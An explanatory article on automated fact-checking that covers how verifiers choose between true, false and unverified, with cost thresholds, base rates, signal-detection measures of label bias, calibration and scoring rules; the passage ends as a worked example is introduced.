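# Abstention, Confident Error and Label Bias in Automated Fact-Checking

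## What an automated fact-checker decides, and what "unverified" can mean

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether factual claims are true. Researchers proposed it as an aid for journalists and moderators, who face more claims than they can check by hand. The software takes a claim, usually searches for relevant evidence, and returns a label. Large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, now do much of this work, both in purpose-built systems and as general chatbots that people ask about something they have seen online.

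An automated fact-checker relies on a verifier, the model or pipeline that reads a claim, usually with evidence, and returns a verdict. Most verifiers choose among three verdicts. "True" and "false" are firm verdicts. The third may be called "unverified", "uncertain" or "not enough information", and a verifier that returns it abstains. Abstaining is often the cautious choice, but a verifier can also abstain on a false claim when it already has the evidence to refute it. Readers can't tell from the label "unverified" whether the verifier had such evidence.

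### From a post to a label

Suppose the public library in the town of Elmsby burns down one evening, and a resident posts "they torched it". The post is wrong because a wiring fault started the fire, but the fire service will need twelve days to establish that.

Before checking starts, a person or program has to restate the post as a claim that makes sense on its own, such as "An arsonist set the fire that destroyed Elmsby library." The system then retrieves evidence. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), which introduced one of the field's standard datasets, describes a simple system that ranks Wikipedia pages by the words they share with the claim, picks out the most similar sentences, and passes them to a verifier, a model that decides whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. Newer systems may write their own search questions and search several times, but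 the verifier still reads only a small selection of the results. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system that limits the selection to eight passages. For the Elmsby claim, the selection might contain a newspaper report from the night of the fire, a police appeal for witnesses and an old article about the building's roof.

The verifier then reads the claim against these passages and returns a verdict. Some systems check the verdict before releasing it. Pavlíček and colleagues' program accepts "supported" or "refuted" only if the model has also marked at least one passage, with reasonable confidence, as pointing to the same verdict. Otherwise, it substitutes "not enough information". None of the selected Elmsby passages gives evidence about the cause of the fire, so "not enough information" is the right answer.

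What the reader sees next depends on the platform. A chatbot user gets a paragraph of text. On X, AI programs write Community Notes, short corrections that appear beneath posts, and Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* lists a report that eight bots write half of them. A note appears only after enough raters with diverse perspectives agree that it is fair and accurate (DiResta, 2026, *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*). Meta has replaced professional fact-checkers in the United States with a similar scheme, and the 2026 midterms were the first nationwide vote under it (Mantzarlis, 2026, *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*). Under such schemes, a program that abstains has no correction to post, so the reader sees the arson claim with nothing beneath it. A platform that labels posts directly can instead print "unverified", show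 the post to fewer people or send it to a human checker.

### Three datasets, three sets of labels

A verifier's possible labels usually come from the dataset its builders trained or tested it on, and the third label serves different purposes in different datasets.

RumourEval, a 2017 research competition on Twitter rumours, asked participants to label each rumour "true" or "false", with no third label for unverified rumours (Derczynski, Bontcheva and colleagues, 2017, *SemEval-2017 Task 8*). Participants also gave a confidence between 0 and 1, which fed into the competition's error score, and the organisers told them to return 0 for a rumour that nobody could verify. The organisers simplified the task deliberately and admitted that many claims are hard to verify, giving the rumours about Vladimir Putin's activities in early 2015 as an example. Their journalists had left 98 of the 297 training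 rumours as unverified.

FEVER, a dataset from 2018, gave abstention its own label. Annotators wrote its 185,445 claims by extracting facts from Wikipedia and altering them, and each claim is labeled "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The labels are based only on Wikipedia, so a claim gets the third label when nothing there could settle it, even if another source could.

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) collected 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated, with evidence from the open web. It kept FEVER's three categories and added a fourth, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The new category covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by omission, such as "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only run unopposed.

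The guidelines for both datasets discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian" but give different answers. Both sets of annotators could find that Shakira is a Colombian singer. Thorne and colleagues advised "not enough information", because a person can hold two citizenships and annotators were not to use their own knowledge. Schlichtkrull and colleagues allowed "refuted", because so much material about Shakira exists that a link to Canada would have turned up. But they chose "not enough evidence" for the claim that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence, since records of an older curfew might never have reached the internet.

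So the AVeriTeC rule depends on whether evidence would be visible if the claim were true. Other projects never treat missing evidence as grounds for refuting a claim. The verification prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that writes out a language model's encyclopedic knowledge and checks it, permits "refuted" only when the evidence explicitly contradicts the claim. Missing evidence always leads to "insufficient". Without this rule, according to the paper, a naive judge treats missing evidence as contrary evidence and overcounts false claims. Neither convention is wrong, but a verifier that follows one will seem to refute too few or too many claims on a dataset that follows the other.

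### Waiting, searching again or changing the checker

On the night of the Elmsby fire, investigators have not yet entered the building, and nobody can say whether the arson claim is true. Even a perfect search would find no evidence to settle it, so a perfect verifier would abstain. The sensible response is to check again later.

Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2016), in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, studied 330 Twitter conversations about rumours, most of them from breaking news such as the 2014 siege of a café in Sydney. Of these, 103 never reached a resolution. Where journalists could identify the tweet that settled a rumour, the median true rumour took about two hours to resolve and the median false one took more than 14. Among rumours that are eventually settled, one that is still open after half a day is therefore more likely to be false than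 it was at the start.

Two weeks later the fire service has published its report, but the search returns the same three articles as before. The verifier abstains again, and given what it has to read it is right to. Yet waiting is now useless. The claim has an answer, and the system needs to search again with better questions or in other places. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, put the distinction precisely: "not enough information" is a property of a claim together with a set of evidence, and a claim can be plainly true or false while the evidence at hand fails to settle it. (Some test items make the judgement artificially easy, for instance by supplying no evidence at all.)

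Poor searches are common enough to matter. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues examined 20 claims by hand, their baseline system's search results contained useful evidence for only 9. With questions written by human annotators, the system would have found correct evidence for 16. The sample is tiny and the search components date from 2023, but some of the obstacles don't depend on the model's quality. DiResta found in 2026 that "many websites hate bots", so a program may be unable to open a page that any person could.

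In the last version of the story, the report is among the passages and its first page gives the investigators' finding that faulty wiring caused the fire, but the verifier still returns "unverified". More searching would not help, because the fault lies in the checker. Pavlíček and colleagues examined 34 claims that their system, built on a small 9-billion-parameter model, had labelled "not enough information" even though each had a definite answer. In 33 cases the model had received the complete evidence. It abstained on 15 of these, and on the other 18 it gave a firm verdict that the checking rules overturned. One of the claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the evidence refuted this, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. The rules then changed the verdict to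 "not enough information" because no passage supported the claim.

A model may also decline for reasons unconnected with evidence. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, lists low confidence in the answer, conflict with human values (such as a risk to safety or privacy) and defects in the question as grounds for declining. The last category includes both questions that no human or model could answer and questions that the supplied context leaves open. That grouping is reasonable for a chatbot, which should decline either way. A fact-checker has more reason to separate them, because it should search again when the context is insufficient but wait when no one could know the answer.

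Asking the model which case applies is unreliable. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models correctly answered about 66% of the items they had declined once the "unknown" option was removed, compared with 50% for guessing, yet they attributed nearly all of those abstentions to the items being unanswerable. The stored evidence is a better guide. The checker failed if the fire service's report is in the packet, and the search failed if the report exists but is not in the packet.

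### Six outcomes and the people they affect

Once the truth about a claim is known, a verdict on it falls into one of six cells.

| | Verdict: true | Verdict: false | Verdict: unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | Correct confirmation | False positive | Abstention on a true claim |
| **The claim is false** | Missed falsehood | Correct refutation | Abstention on a false claim |

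A false positive is a true claim that the verifier labels false. It is called a positive because the system is built to detect falsehood. Usage varies, and *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) applies the term to any verdict on a claim's truth that a model gives when its search has not returned the matching fact-check summary, so even a correct verdict can count as a false positive.

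A false positive first hurts whoever made the claim. If an Elmsby electrician posts that faulty wiring caused the fire and a platform wrongly marks this as false, the electrician loses credibility, and owners of buildings with the same wiring miss the warning. Something similar happened in October 2026 with a Google tool that detects AI-made images rather than false claims. The British charity Full Fact (2026) found that the tool had flagged five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the tool.

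A missed falsehood is a false claim that the verifier labels true. It hurts readers who rely on the label and anyone the claim accuses, who in Elmsby might be a teenager the neighbours already suspect. Chatbots make this error in practice. Over five months from February 2026, Full Fact (2026) asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models neutrally worded questions about claims it was about to debunk, and recorded 39 major errors. In most of the errors it lists, the chatbot accepted something false, such as an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair flight. In a few, the chatbot rejected something true, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated. Full Fact did not say how many questions it asked, so the error rate can't be calculated. Google objected that the test used out-of-date models through a channel for developers.

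Either mistake is a confident error if the verifier outputs it with no sign of doubt. A verdict of "probably false, but the only source is a single news report" gives readers some reason to keep looking, which a bare "false" does not.

Abstentions cause harm more slowly. When the claim is true, the electrician doesn't get a confirmation that the evidence might have supported, and readers who needed the information may hesitate to use it. When the claim is false, the rumour keeps circulating uncorrected and the teenager remains under suspicion. In both cases, a human checker may have to redo the work. The two correct verdicts are unfair to nobody, including the resident who blamed arsonists.

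Some claims are hard to place in the table. On the night of the fire, nobody knows which row the arson claim belongs in, and cherry-picked claims, which AVeriTeC labels separately, fit neither row well.

The share of claims that falls into each cell depends on three quantities. Coverage is the share of claims that receive a firm verdict. It is a poor measure of quality on its own because a verifier can reach full coverage by guessing, so *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) pairs it with the error rate on the claims a system decides.

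Calibration is how closely a verifier's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right at that confidence. If a well-calibrated verifier reports 80% confidence on each of a hundred verdicts, about eighty of them will be right. Many systems abstain when confidence drops below a set level, so poor calibration will make them abstain on claims they would have judged correctly or give verdicts they should have withheld.

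The base rate is the share of false claims among those a verifier is given, and it varies widely between news events and between datasets. In *All-in-one*, Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga (2018) counted rumour threads on Twitter by news event. False rumours made up 72 of the 470 threads (15%) about a shooting in Ottawa, but 222 of the 229 threads (97%) about a secret Prince concert in Toronto. FEVER's test set has equal numbers of supported, refuted and undecidable claims, while 62% of AVeriTeC's test claims are refuted, because journalists tend to investigate claims that are false or misleading. A verifier that could not tell true from false but always answered "refuted" would be right on 62% of AVeriTeC's test claims and a third of FEVER's.

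## Where the line between a verdict and "unverified" should fall, and how label bias moves it

A verifier's evidence makes a claim more or less likely to be false but seldom proves it either way. Whoever builds the system must therefore choose two cut-offs for that likelihood, one between "false" and "unverified" and one between "unverified" and "true". The right place for each depends on how much harm the possible mistakes do.

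### A price for each mistake

Let p be the probability that the claim is false, given the evidence. Let A be the cost of a false positive, B the cost of a missed falsehood and u the cost of abstaining, and let correct verdicts cost nothing. The expected cost of a verdict is then the cost of the mistake multiplied by the chance of making it:

- "false" costs (1 − p) × A, since it is a mistake only if the claim is true
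- "true" costs p × B, since it is a mistake only if the claim is false
- "unverified" costs u either way

The best verdict is the one with the lowest expected loss. "False" has a lower expected loss than "unverified" when (1 − p) × A < u, or p > 1 − u/A. "True" has a lower expected loss than "unverified" when p × B < u, or p < u/B. The verifier should abstain when p is between u/B and 1 − u/A.

Suppose the platform in Elmsby sends every unverified claim to a human checker and counts each check as one unit of loss (u = 1). Its managers judge that marking a true post as false is ten times as bad as a check (A = 10), and that confirming a false post is four times as bad (B = 4). The verifier should then return "false" when p, the probability that the claim is false, is above 0.9, and "true" when p is below 0.25. At p = 0.6, the expected loss is 4 for "false", 2.4 for "true" and 1 for "unverified",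 so the verifier should return "unverified" even though the claim is more likely false than true.

Only the ratios between the costs matter, so the managers have to say how many human checks they would pay for to prevent one damaged reputation, but they don't have to put a value on the reputation itself. If checks become expensive enough, the middle zone disappears, which with these error costs happens when u reaches A × B/(A + B), or about 2.9. Beyond that point the verifier should always return a firm verdict, switching from "true" to "false" at p = A/(A + B), or about 0.71.

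Chow derived this kind of rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that could reject an item instead of classifying it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it for two classes and a single rejection cost c. The system chooses one class if its probability is above 1 − c, chooses the other if that probability is below c, and rejects in between. This is the rule above with A = B and c = u/A. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives the threshold in terms of a ratio: the cost of rejecting minus the cost of being right, divided by the cost of being wrong minus the cost of being right. The threshold depends only on these differences, so the cost of a correct verdict can be set to zero without loss of generality.

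To apply the rule, a verifier needs to know only which side of a threshold p falls on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out. The Elmsby verdict is the same whether p is 0.92 or 0.99. But an error that moves p across a threshold changes the outcome, and Chow assumed that the probabilities were known exactly. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues found the rule performed poorly when the estimates contained significant errors. They proposed a separate rejection threshold for each class. Builders of verifiers face the same difficulty, so many fit their thresholds to data instead of calculating them from costs.

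### When abstaining costs more on one side

So far "unverified" has cost the same whatever the truth. In Elmsby, though, a delayed warning about the wiring and a teenager left under suspicion need not cost the same. Write u_T for the cost of abstaining on a true claim and u_F for the cost of abstaining on a false one. The expected cost of "unverified" becomes (1 − p) × u_T + p × u_F. Comparing this with the costs of the firm verdicts gives two new thresholds, valid as long as abstaining costs less than the corresponding error:

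- return "false" when p > (A − u_T) / (A − u_T + u_F)
- return "true" when p < u_T / (u_T + B − u_F)

When both abstention penalties are 1, these formulas again give 0.9 and 0.25. The table keeps A = 10 and B = 4 and varies the penalty for abstaining.

| Cost of abstaining on a true claim | Cost of abstaining on a false claim | Return "true" below | Return "false" above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
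| 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.94 |

Doubling the penalty for abstaining on false claims makes both "false" and "true" easier to reach. "True" becomes easier to reach because, if the claim turns out to be false, "unverified" now reduces the penalty by only 2 units compared with "true", rather than 3. Both thresholds fall only when the penalty for abstaining on true claims also decreases, as in the row with penalties of 0.5 and 2. The verifier should then return "false" more readily and "true" less readily.

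In the extreme case, labelling a false claim "unverified" does as much harm as labelling it "true". "Unverified" is then never a better choice than "true", however weak the evidence. This could happen if readers ignored the "unverified" label and went on believing the rumour, so estimates of each label's harm should account for how readers react.

### What the base rate does

None of these thresholds contains the base rate. The base rate matters because it changes p.

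Suppose a verifier reads 10,000 claims, 5% of which are false. It flags 450 of the 500 false claims (90%) and 380 of the 9,500 true ones (4%), so 380 of its 830 flags, or 46%, are wrong. If the flag is the only evidence against a claim, the probability that the claim is false is 0.54. Under Elmsby's penalties, printing "false" on it has an expected loss of 4.6, so the platform should print "unverified".

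If the same verifier checks 10,000 claims of which 90% are false, it raises 8,140 flags, and only 40 are wrong. Most of its errors are now in its "true" verdicts. It labels 1,860 claims "true", and 900 of those are false, compared with 50 of 9,170 when the base rate was 5%.

The 90% figure is close to the proportion in fact-checkers' archives. *Fact-check?* (2026), which compares ways of correcting claims online, counted the ratings that 39 fact-checking organisations gave to 115,952 claims. The organisations rated 8% of them true, or 11% including "mostly true". *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) grouped the ratings of 214,646 claims from ClaimReview, a shared format for publishing fact-checks. Of these, 76.3% were rated false or misleading, 19.4% unclear and 4.3% true. Excluding the unclear claims, about 95% were false or misleading.

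These proportions describe the claims fact-checkers publish, which differ greatly from the claims people make. According to *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), fact-checkers choose claims that seem worth checking and don't publish every investigation, which skews their output towards clear-cut falsehoods. A chatbot can't choose claims this way. X users ask Grok about whatever they have seen, and *Fact-check?* found that roughly half of the posts they questioned were accurate.

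A verifier trained on an archive and then put to work on ordinary posts will therefore be too ready to return "false", even if its probabilities were perfectly calibrated on the archive. The size of the error is easiest to see in odds, the chance that a claim is false divided by the chance that it is true. Say the verifier reports p = 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. In an archive where 90% of claims are false, the odds were already 9 to 1 before it read anything, so the evidence multiplied them by only 11. Where 5% of claims are false, the odds start at 1 to 19, and the same evidence raises them to 11 to 19. That is a probability of 0.37. A verdict of "false" with 99% confidence should have been "unverified". (The calculation assumes that true claims and false claims each come with the same kinds of evidence in both places.)

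### Telling label bias apart from ability

A verifier has label bias when its thresholds are set where neither the penalties nor the base rate justifies them, so one that returns "false" for nine claims in ten may be working correctly. Under Elmsby's penalties, a verifier that returns "false" whenever p exceeds 0.6 is biased towards "false", because a claim at p = 0.7 gets a verdict with an expected penalty of 3 when the penalty for "unverified" would be 1. Thresholds set too far apart bias a verifier towards "unverified". Moving the thresholds corrects either bias, but it won't help a verifier that assigns much the same p to true and false claims.

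Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, measures the two things separately. Treat a false claim as the signal. H is the share of false claims that the verifier labels false, and F is the share of true claims that it labels false. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then:

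- sensitivity, d' = z(H) − z(F), measures how well the verifier tells false claims from true ones
- the criterion, c = −½(z(H) + z(F)), measures how much evidence it takes to produce the verdict "false"

The usual picture behind these formulas is two bell curves of equal width on a scale of evidence, one for true claims and one for false claims. Sensitivity is the distance between their peaks. The criterion is the point on the scale above which the verifier returns "false", measured from halfway between the peaks.

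Two verifiers can both have d' = 2 but differ in c. One with c = 0 catches 84% of false claims and mislabels 16% of true ones, while one with c = 1 catches 50% and mislabels 2.3%. They separate true claims from false ones equally well, but on an even mix of the two, the first is 84% accurate and the second 74%.

| | c = 0 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| False claims labelled false | 84% | 50% |
| True claims labelled false | 16% | 2.3% |
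| Accuracy when half the claims are false | 84% | 74% |
| Accuracy when 5% of the claims are false | 84% | 95% |

So a ranking by accuracy can reverse when someone changes the mix of claims in the test. *GeoContext* (2026), which measures how well models that read images can confirm claims about a location, rejects raw accuracy for this reason. (*GeoContext* treats true claims as the signal, so its "false alarms" are missed falsehoods in the terms used here.)

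A verifier that catches all ten false claims in a small test has H = 1, and z(1) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies signal detection to people checking AI-written work, recommends adding half a case to each count, which makes H 10.5/11, or 0.95. It also warns that a test that scores only the errors people catch will reward them for being suspicious, so it recommends including statements that are surprising but true.

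It also gives a formula for the best criterion when the only choices are "true" and "false". If correct verdicts carry no penalty, a verifier should answer "false" only when the evidence favours falsehood by a factor of at least (share of true claims / share of false claims) × A/B. With Elmsby's values for A and B, the factor is 47.5 when 5% of claims are false, which gives c = 1.9 for a verifier with d' = 2. When 90% of claims are false, the factor is 0.28 and the best criterion is −0.6. A criterion far from zero is therefore not evidence of bias until someone has compared it with the best criterion for those penalties and that base rate.

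### Three labels need two criteria

A verifier that can abstain has two cut-offs on the scale of evidence, so a single value of c can't describe it. Suppose two verifiers label the same claims "false", but one labels the rest "true" and the other labels them "unverified". They have the same H and F but very different effects on an Elmsby rumour.

The formula above gives the upper criterion, which separates "false" from the other two labels. It also gives the lower criterion if "false" and "unverified" are counted together, so that H is the share of false claims that did not receive "true" and F is the share of true claims that did not receive "true".

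The next table shows where both criteria belong for a verifier with d' = 2, using the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.25 and the bell curves described above.

| Base rate | Upper criterion | Lower criterion | False claims labelled false / unverified / true | True claims labelled false / unverified / true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.57 | 0.92 | 6% / 47% / 47% | under 0.1% / 3% / 97% |
| 50% | 1.10 | −0.55 | 46% / 48% / 6% | 2% / 31% / 67% |
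| 90% | 0.00 | −1.65 | 84% / 15% / 0.4% | 16% / 58% / 26% |

A verifier with the same ability and the same penalties should refute 6% of false claims in one setting and 84% in another. In the top row, nearly half of the false claims are labeled "true" because B, the penalty for a missed falsehood, equals only four human checks. Managers who can't accept that outcome have set B too low.

The gap between the criteria is 1.65 in every row. A change in the base rate moves both criteria by the same amount in the same direction, while the penalties set the distance between them. A verifier is therefore biased towards "false" if both criteria are too low, and towards "unverified" if the gap is too wide. The proper gap also depends on the verifier's ability. It would be 3.3 for a verifier with d' = 1, so a weak verifier that abstains often may have no label bias.

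The wording of a prompt can move one criterion without moving the other. The rule in *LLMpedia* against treating missing evidence as refutation raises the upper criterion but does not directly affect the line between "supported" and "insufficient".

A single scale is still a simplification because it puts a claim with no evidence at the same midpoint as a claim with strong evidence on both sides. A human checker would treat the two differently.

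### Which way verifiers lean

Two studies from 2026 that tested fact-checking directly found that label bias depends on both the dataset and the model. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) compared systems across several benchmarks and found that the models returned "refutes" too often on AVeriTeC. On ClimateCheck, whose claims come from social media, they tended towards "not enough information" even when the evidence supported the claim, because posts phrase the science differently from the evidence. A correction fitted to one of these datasets could worsen the bias on the other.

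*DeepSciVerify* (2026) tested several models on 565 scientific claims, each paired with the abstract of a paper. The models had to decide whether the abstract supported the claim, contradicted it or did not give enough information. They ranged from cautious to overconfident. The Claude model tended to give firm verdicts rather than answer "not enough information", while GPT-4 spread its answers more evenly. Because of these differences, the system's designers used cautious models for the first pass and GPT-4 for the closer reading of passages.

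Counts like these show a surplus of one label. For general ways of measuring and removing a lean, one has to look outside fact-checking.

### Measuring a lean and dividing it out

In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) tested ten language models on 279 classification tasks. None of their task categories was fact-checking, although 15 tasks involved judging whether one text follows from another, which resembles a verifier's final step. The models date from 2023 and had at most 40 billion parameters, so their scores are out of date, but the two measures of label bias are still useful.

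One measure, called BiasScore, averages the probability that the model gives each label and then measures how far the averages are from an even split. The averaging weights every correct label equally so that the mix of examples doesn't matter. The other measure is the relative standard deviation of accuracy across the labels, which is low when a model does equally well on every kind of item.

BiasScore and relative standard deviation can disagree sharply. A verifier that gave "false" a probability of 0.55 and "true" 0.45 on every claim would have a BiasScore of only 0.05. But it would always return "false", so it would be right on every false claim and wrong on every true one. With equal numbers of each, its relative standard deviation would be 1. The measures also disagreed in practice. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, evened out accuracy across labels but often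 moved the average probabilities further from an even split.

With two or fewer worked examples in the prompt, the models had relative standard deviations of 0.6 or higher. Eight examples lowered this to about 0.4, and adding more helped little.

The standard correction for label bias divides the probability a verifier gives each label by its average probability for that label over balanced claims. Suppose those averages are 0.60 for "false", 0.25 for "unverified" and 0.15 for "true", and the verifier gives a new claim probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. "False" has the highest probability, but the corrected scores are 0.83, 1.20 and 1.33, so "true" ranks highest after correction.

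The averages are hard to estimate. An earlier method, contextual calibration, replaces the item with an empty placeholder such as "N/A" and records the model's answer. Reif and Schwartz found that this gave little or no gain and could increase the bias of instruction-tuned models. They suspected that such inputs are too unlike the models' training data. Their own method, leave-one-out calibration, uses the worked examples already in the prompt. It removes one example, has the model label it using the others, and repeats this for each example. It then averages the results within each correct label, and then across labels, to get the estimate. With eight or 16 examples, the method beat the other two calibration methods on performance and on both measures of bias, though considerable differences between labels remained.

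The correction alone is not enough for a fact-checker. It uses an even split as the ideal and doesn't account for costs or the base rate, so it removes justified leanings along with unjustified ones. The builder would have to adjust the corrected probabilities to the expected base rate and then apply the cost thresholds.

### What training and stated base rates do to the criterion

Several studies in 2026 applied signal detection theory to language models. The three described here show what can and can't shift a criterion, though none of them tested fact-checking with evidence.

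Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, asked three small models trivia questions and used the probability each model gave its own answer as the evidence that the answer was right. The instruction-tuned and base versions of Llama 3 had almost the same sensitivity, differing by 0.055, but their criteria differed by 0.48, with the tuned model readier to treat its answers as correct. This exploratory comparison covered only one pair of models, but it fits the idea that instruction tuning changes when a model commits to an answer more than it changes the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

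In this experiment, a cautious prompt barely moved the criterion and lowered sensitivity, though it made the tuned Llama model decline 10.6% of questions and a Mistral model 8.0%. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, shifted the criterion but also changed the answers and lowered accuracy. Cacioli notes that an abstention threshold is itself a criterion. Applying one to finished answers avoids these side effects because the answers stay the same. Cacioli also found that the evidence curves for correct and incorrect answers had unequal widths in every condition, so the equal-width formulas for d' and c are approximations for these models.

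Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, tested 44 open models on a different task, judging whether using a tool would improve a physical situation, such as running a humidifier in a damp room. Larger models within a family had higher sensitivity, but size did not determine the criterion. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had criteria on opposite sides of neutral. Of the 21 models whose criterion could be determined, 18 answered "yes" less often than the facts warranted.

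Some of that reluctance was a bias toward the word "no". Dong and colleagues also asked the questions in reverse ("Is using the tool a mistake?"), so that "no" meant going ahead. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, the bias toward "no" explained nearly all of the apparent caution. The other 12 were cautious under both wordings. The same check would be easy to run on a verifier by asking whether each claim is true, asking again whether it is false, and seeing whether the verdicts agree.

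Dong and colleagues also moved the criterion deliberately, either by adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations or by training the model to imitate a copy of itself with that pattern added. The training shifted the criterion without a significant change in sensitivity. Accuracy rose in models that had been too cautious and fell in those that had been too permissive, as the theory predicts.

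Of these studies, *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) is the closest to fact-checking. It compared six models before and after post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. One test asked the models, without giving them any evidence, whether simple statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Before post-training, two of them answered "False" almost every time, with criteria 2.6 and 3.0 units from neutral. Yet a simple classifier could perfectly separate the true statements from the false ones using the models' internal activations. Fine-tuning on example conversations repaired the answers, raising one model's sensitivity from 0.80 to 3.36 and the other's from −0.88 to the maximum the test could register.

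But post-training lowered sensitivity by an average of 0.34 on Laubrock's main task, which was deciding whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The training data for two of the models contained thousands of true-or-false questions, but Laubrock found no examples of the authorship task in that data. In a follow-up experiment, about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship examples from news articles made one model much better on news but worse than chance on short chat messages.

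Laubrock also told the models what share of the texts came from an AI. Changing the stated share from 20% to 80% should shift the log-odds of the answer "AI" by 2.77, the natural logarithm of 16. Before post-training, the models shifted by 6% to 51% of that amount. Afterwards, five of the six shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. The size of the overshoot depended on the wording, and part of it came from post-trained models giving more extreme log-odds in general.

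If verifiers behave similarly, putting the base rate in the prompt is a risky way to correct for it. Suppose a verifier works from a base rate of 50% false claims and gives one claim a p of 0.9. If only 5% of claims are false, p should drop to 0.32, which at Elmsby's prices means "unverified". A verifier that shifted twice as far in log-odds would give 0.02 and return "true". It is safer to leave the base rate out of the prompt and calculate the adjustment to p afterwards.

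### Examples in the prompt

Builders often put a few solved cases in a verifier's prompt. The labels on those cases can act as an unstated base rate. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) found in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* that this effect may occur in only one direction.

In their test, a small Llama model accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos by comparing them with reference answers, which is a different task from fact-checking. The answers stayed fixed while the four examples in the prompt changed. People accepted 56.5% of the answers in one dataset and 63.5% in the other. The model stayed within 2.5 points of those figures with balanced examples, and within 1.5 points with one accepted example and three rejected. With three accepted and one rejected, it accepted 86% and 83%, which is 29.5 and 19.5 points more than people did. In the first dataset, that prompt produced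 66 wrong acceptances and seven wrong rejections.

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model was already biased towards accepting, so mostly accepted examples led it to accept many borderline cases, while mostly rejected examples only offset the existing bias. They did not record the probabilities that would confirm this. The finding also rests on one skewed set of examples in each direction, and the set with mostly accepted examples contained a different mix of question types. Prompts with a single example provided some support, as the model accepted more often when the example showed an acceptance than when it showed a rejection.

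Averaging could explain why this seems to conflict with Reif and Schwartz, who found that an imbalance among eight examples hardly mattered until one label supplied at least seven of them. They averaged over 197 two-label tasks and over imbalances in both directions, which could easily hide an effect that appears only when the examples agree with a model's existing lean.

A verifier's prompt can contain a more uneven mix of labels than any Ahmad and colleagues tried. Eight examples drawn at random from a fact-checking archive would typically include seven false claims and one true one. For a model that already returns "refutes" too often, as the models on AVeriTeC did, their account predicts that a skew toward false claims would do the most damage. Neither study tested such a skew on a verifier with three labels. Using equal numbers of true, false and unverified examples is still an easy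 precaution, and the thresholds can then account for the base rate and the harm from each kind of error.

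## Scoring a verifier that sometimes declines to answer

After choosing the thresholds, a builder still has to test the verifier with them, usually on claims whose truth is already known. With two labels, the share of right answers is an obvious score. If the verifier can also answer "unverified", someone has to decide how to score an abstention, and different choices can rank the same verifiers in opposite orders.

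### Four scores from three counts

Suppose a test has N claims, each known to be true or false. The verifier gives C correct firm verdicts and W wrong ones, and abstains on U claims, so N = C + W + U. Four common scores are ratios of these counts.

| Score | Formula | How a verifier can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | (C + W) / N | Guess on every claim |
| Standard accuracy | C / N | Guess whenever unsure |
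| Selective accuracy | C / (C + W) | Answer only the easiest claims |
| Abstention-friendly accuracy | (C + U) / N | Abstain on every claim |

Abstention-friendly accuracy is the same as 1 − W/N, so it depends only on the number of wrong verdicts. A verifier that always abstains scores 100%. Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Truth*, report it for nine models, sensibly alongside selective accuracy and coverage. Selective accuracy is nearly as easy to inflate, because a verifier that answers one claim in a thousand and gets it right also scores 100%. (If it answers none, the score is 0/0 and has no value.)

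Standard accuracy has the opposite weakness because it gives an abstention no more credit than a wrong verdict. A verifier that abstains on 20% of claims could therefore expect to gain ten percentage points by replacing every "unverified" with a coin toss.

Standard accuracy equals selective accuracy multiplied by coverage. A reader who knows N, coverage and selective accuracy can therefore recover all three counts and work out the other scores, apart from rounding.

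These formulas are for tests in which every claim is true or false. In FEVER, "not enough information" is the right answer for a third of the test claims, so an abstention can be right or wrong. A verifier that always abstained would get a third of the labels right, so counting all its abstentions as errors, or all as safe, would be misleading.

### Ninety-five claims and two errors

*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) gives a small worked example. Evidence Chain Evaluation is a fact-checking agent built on GPT-5.4. It can search the web, search for academic papers and run code. After at most eight rounds, it returns "confirmed", "refuted" or "uncertain" with a confidence between 0 and 1. Whether it abstains depends on the model's own judgment of whether the evidence is good enough, rather than on a formula.

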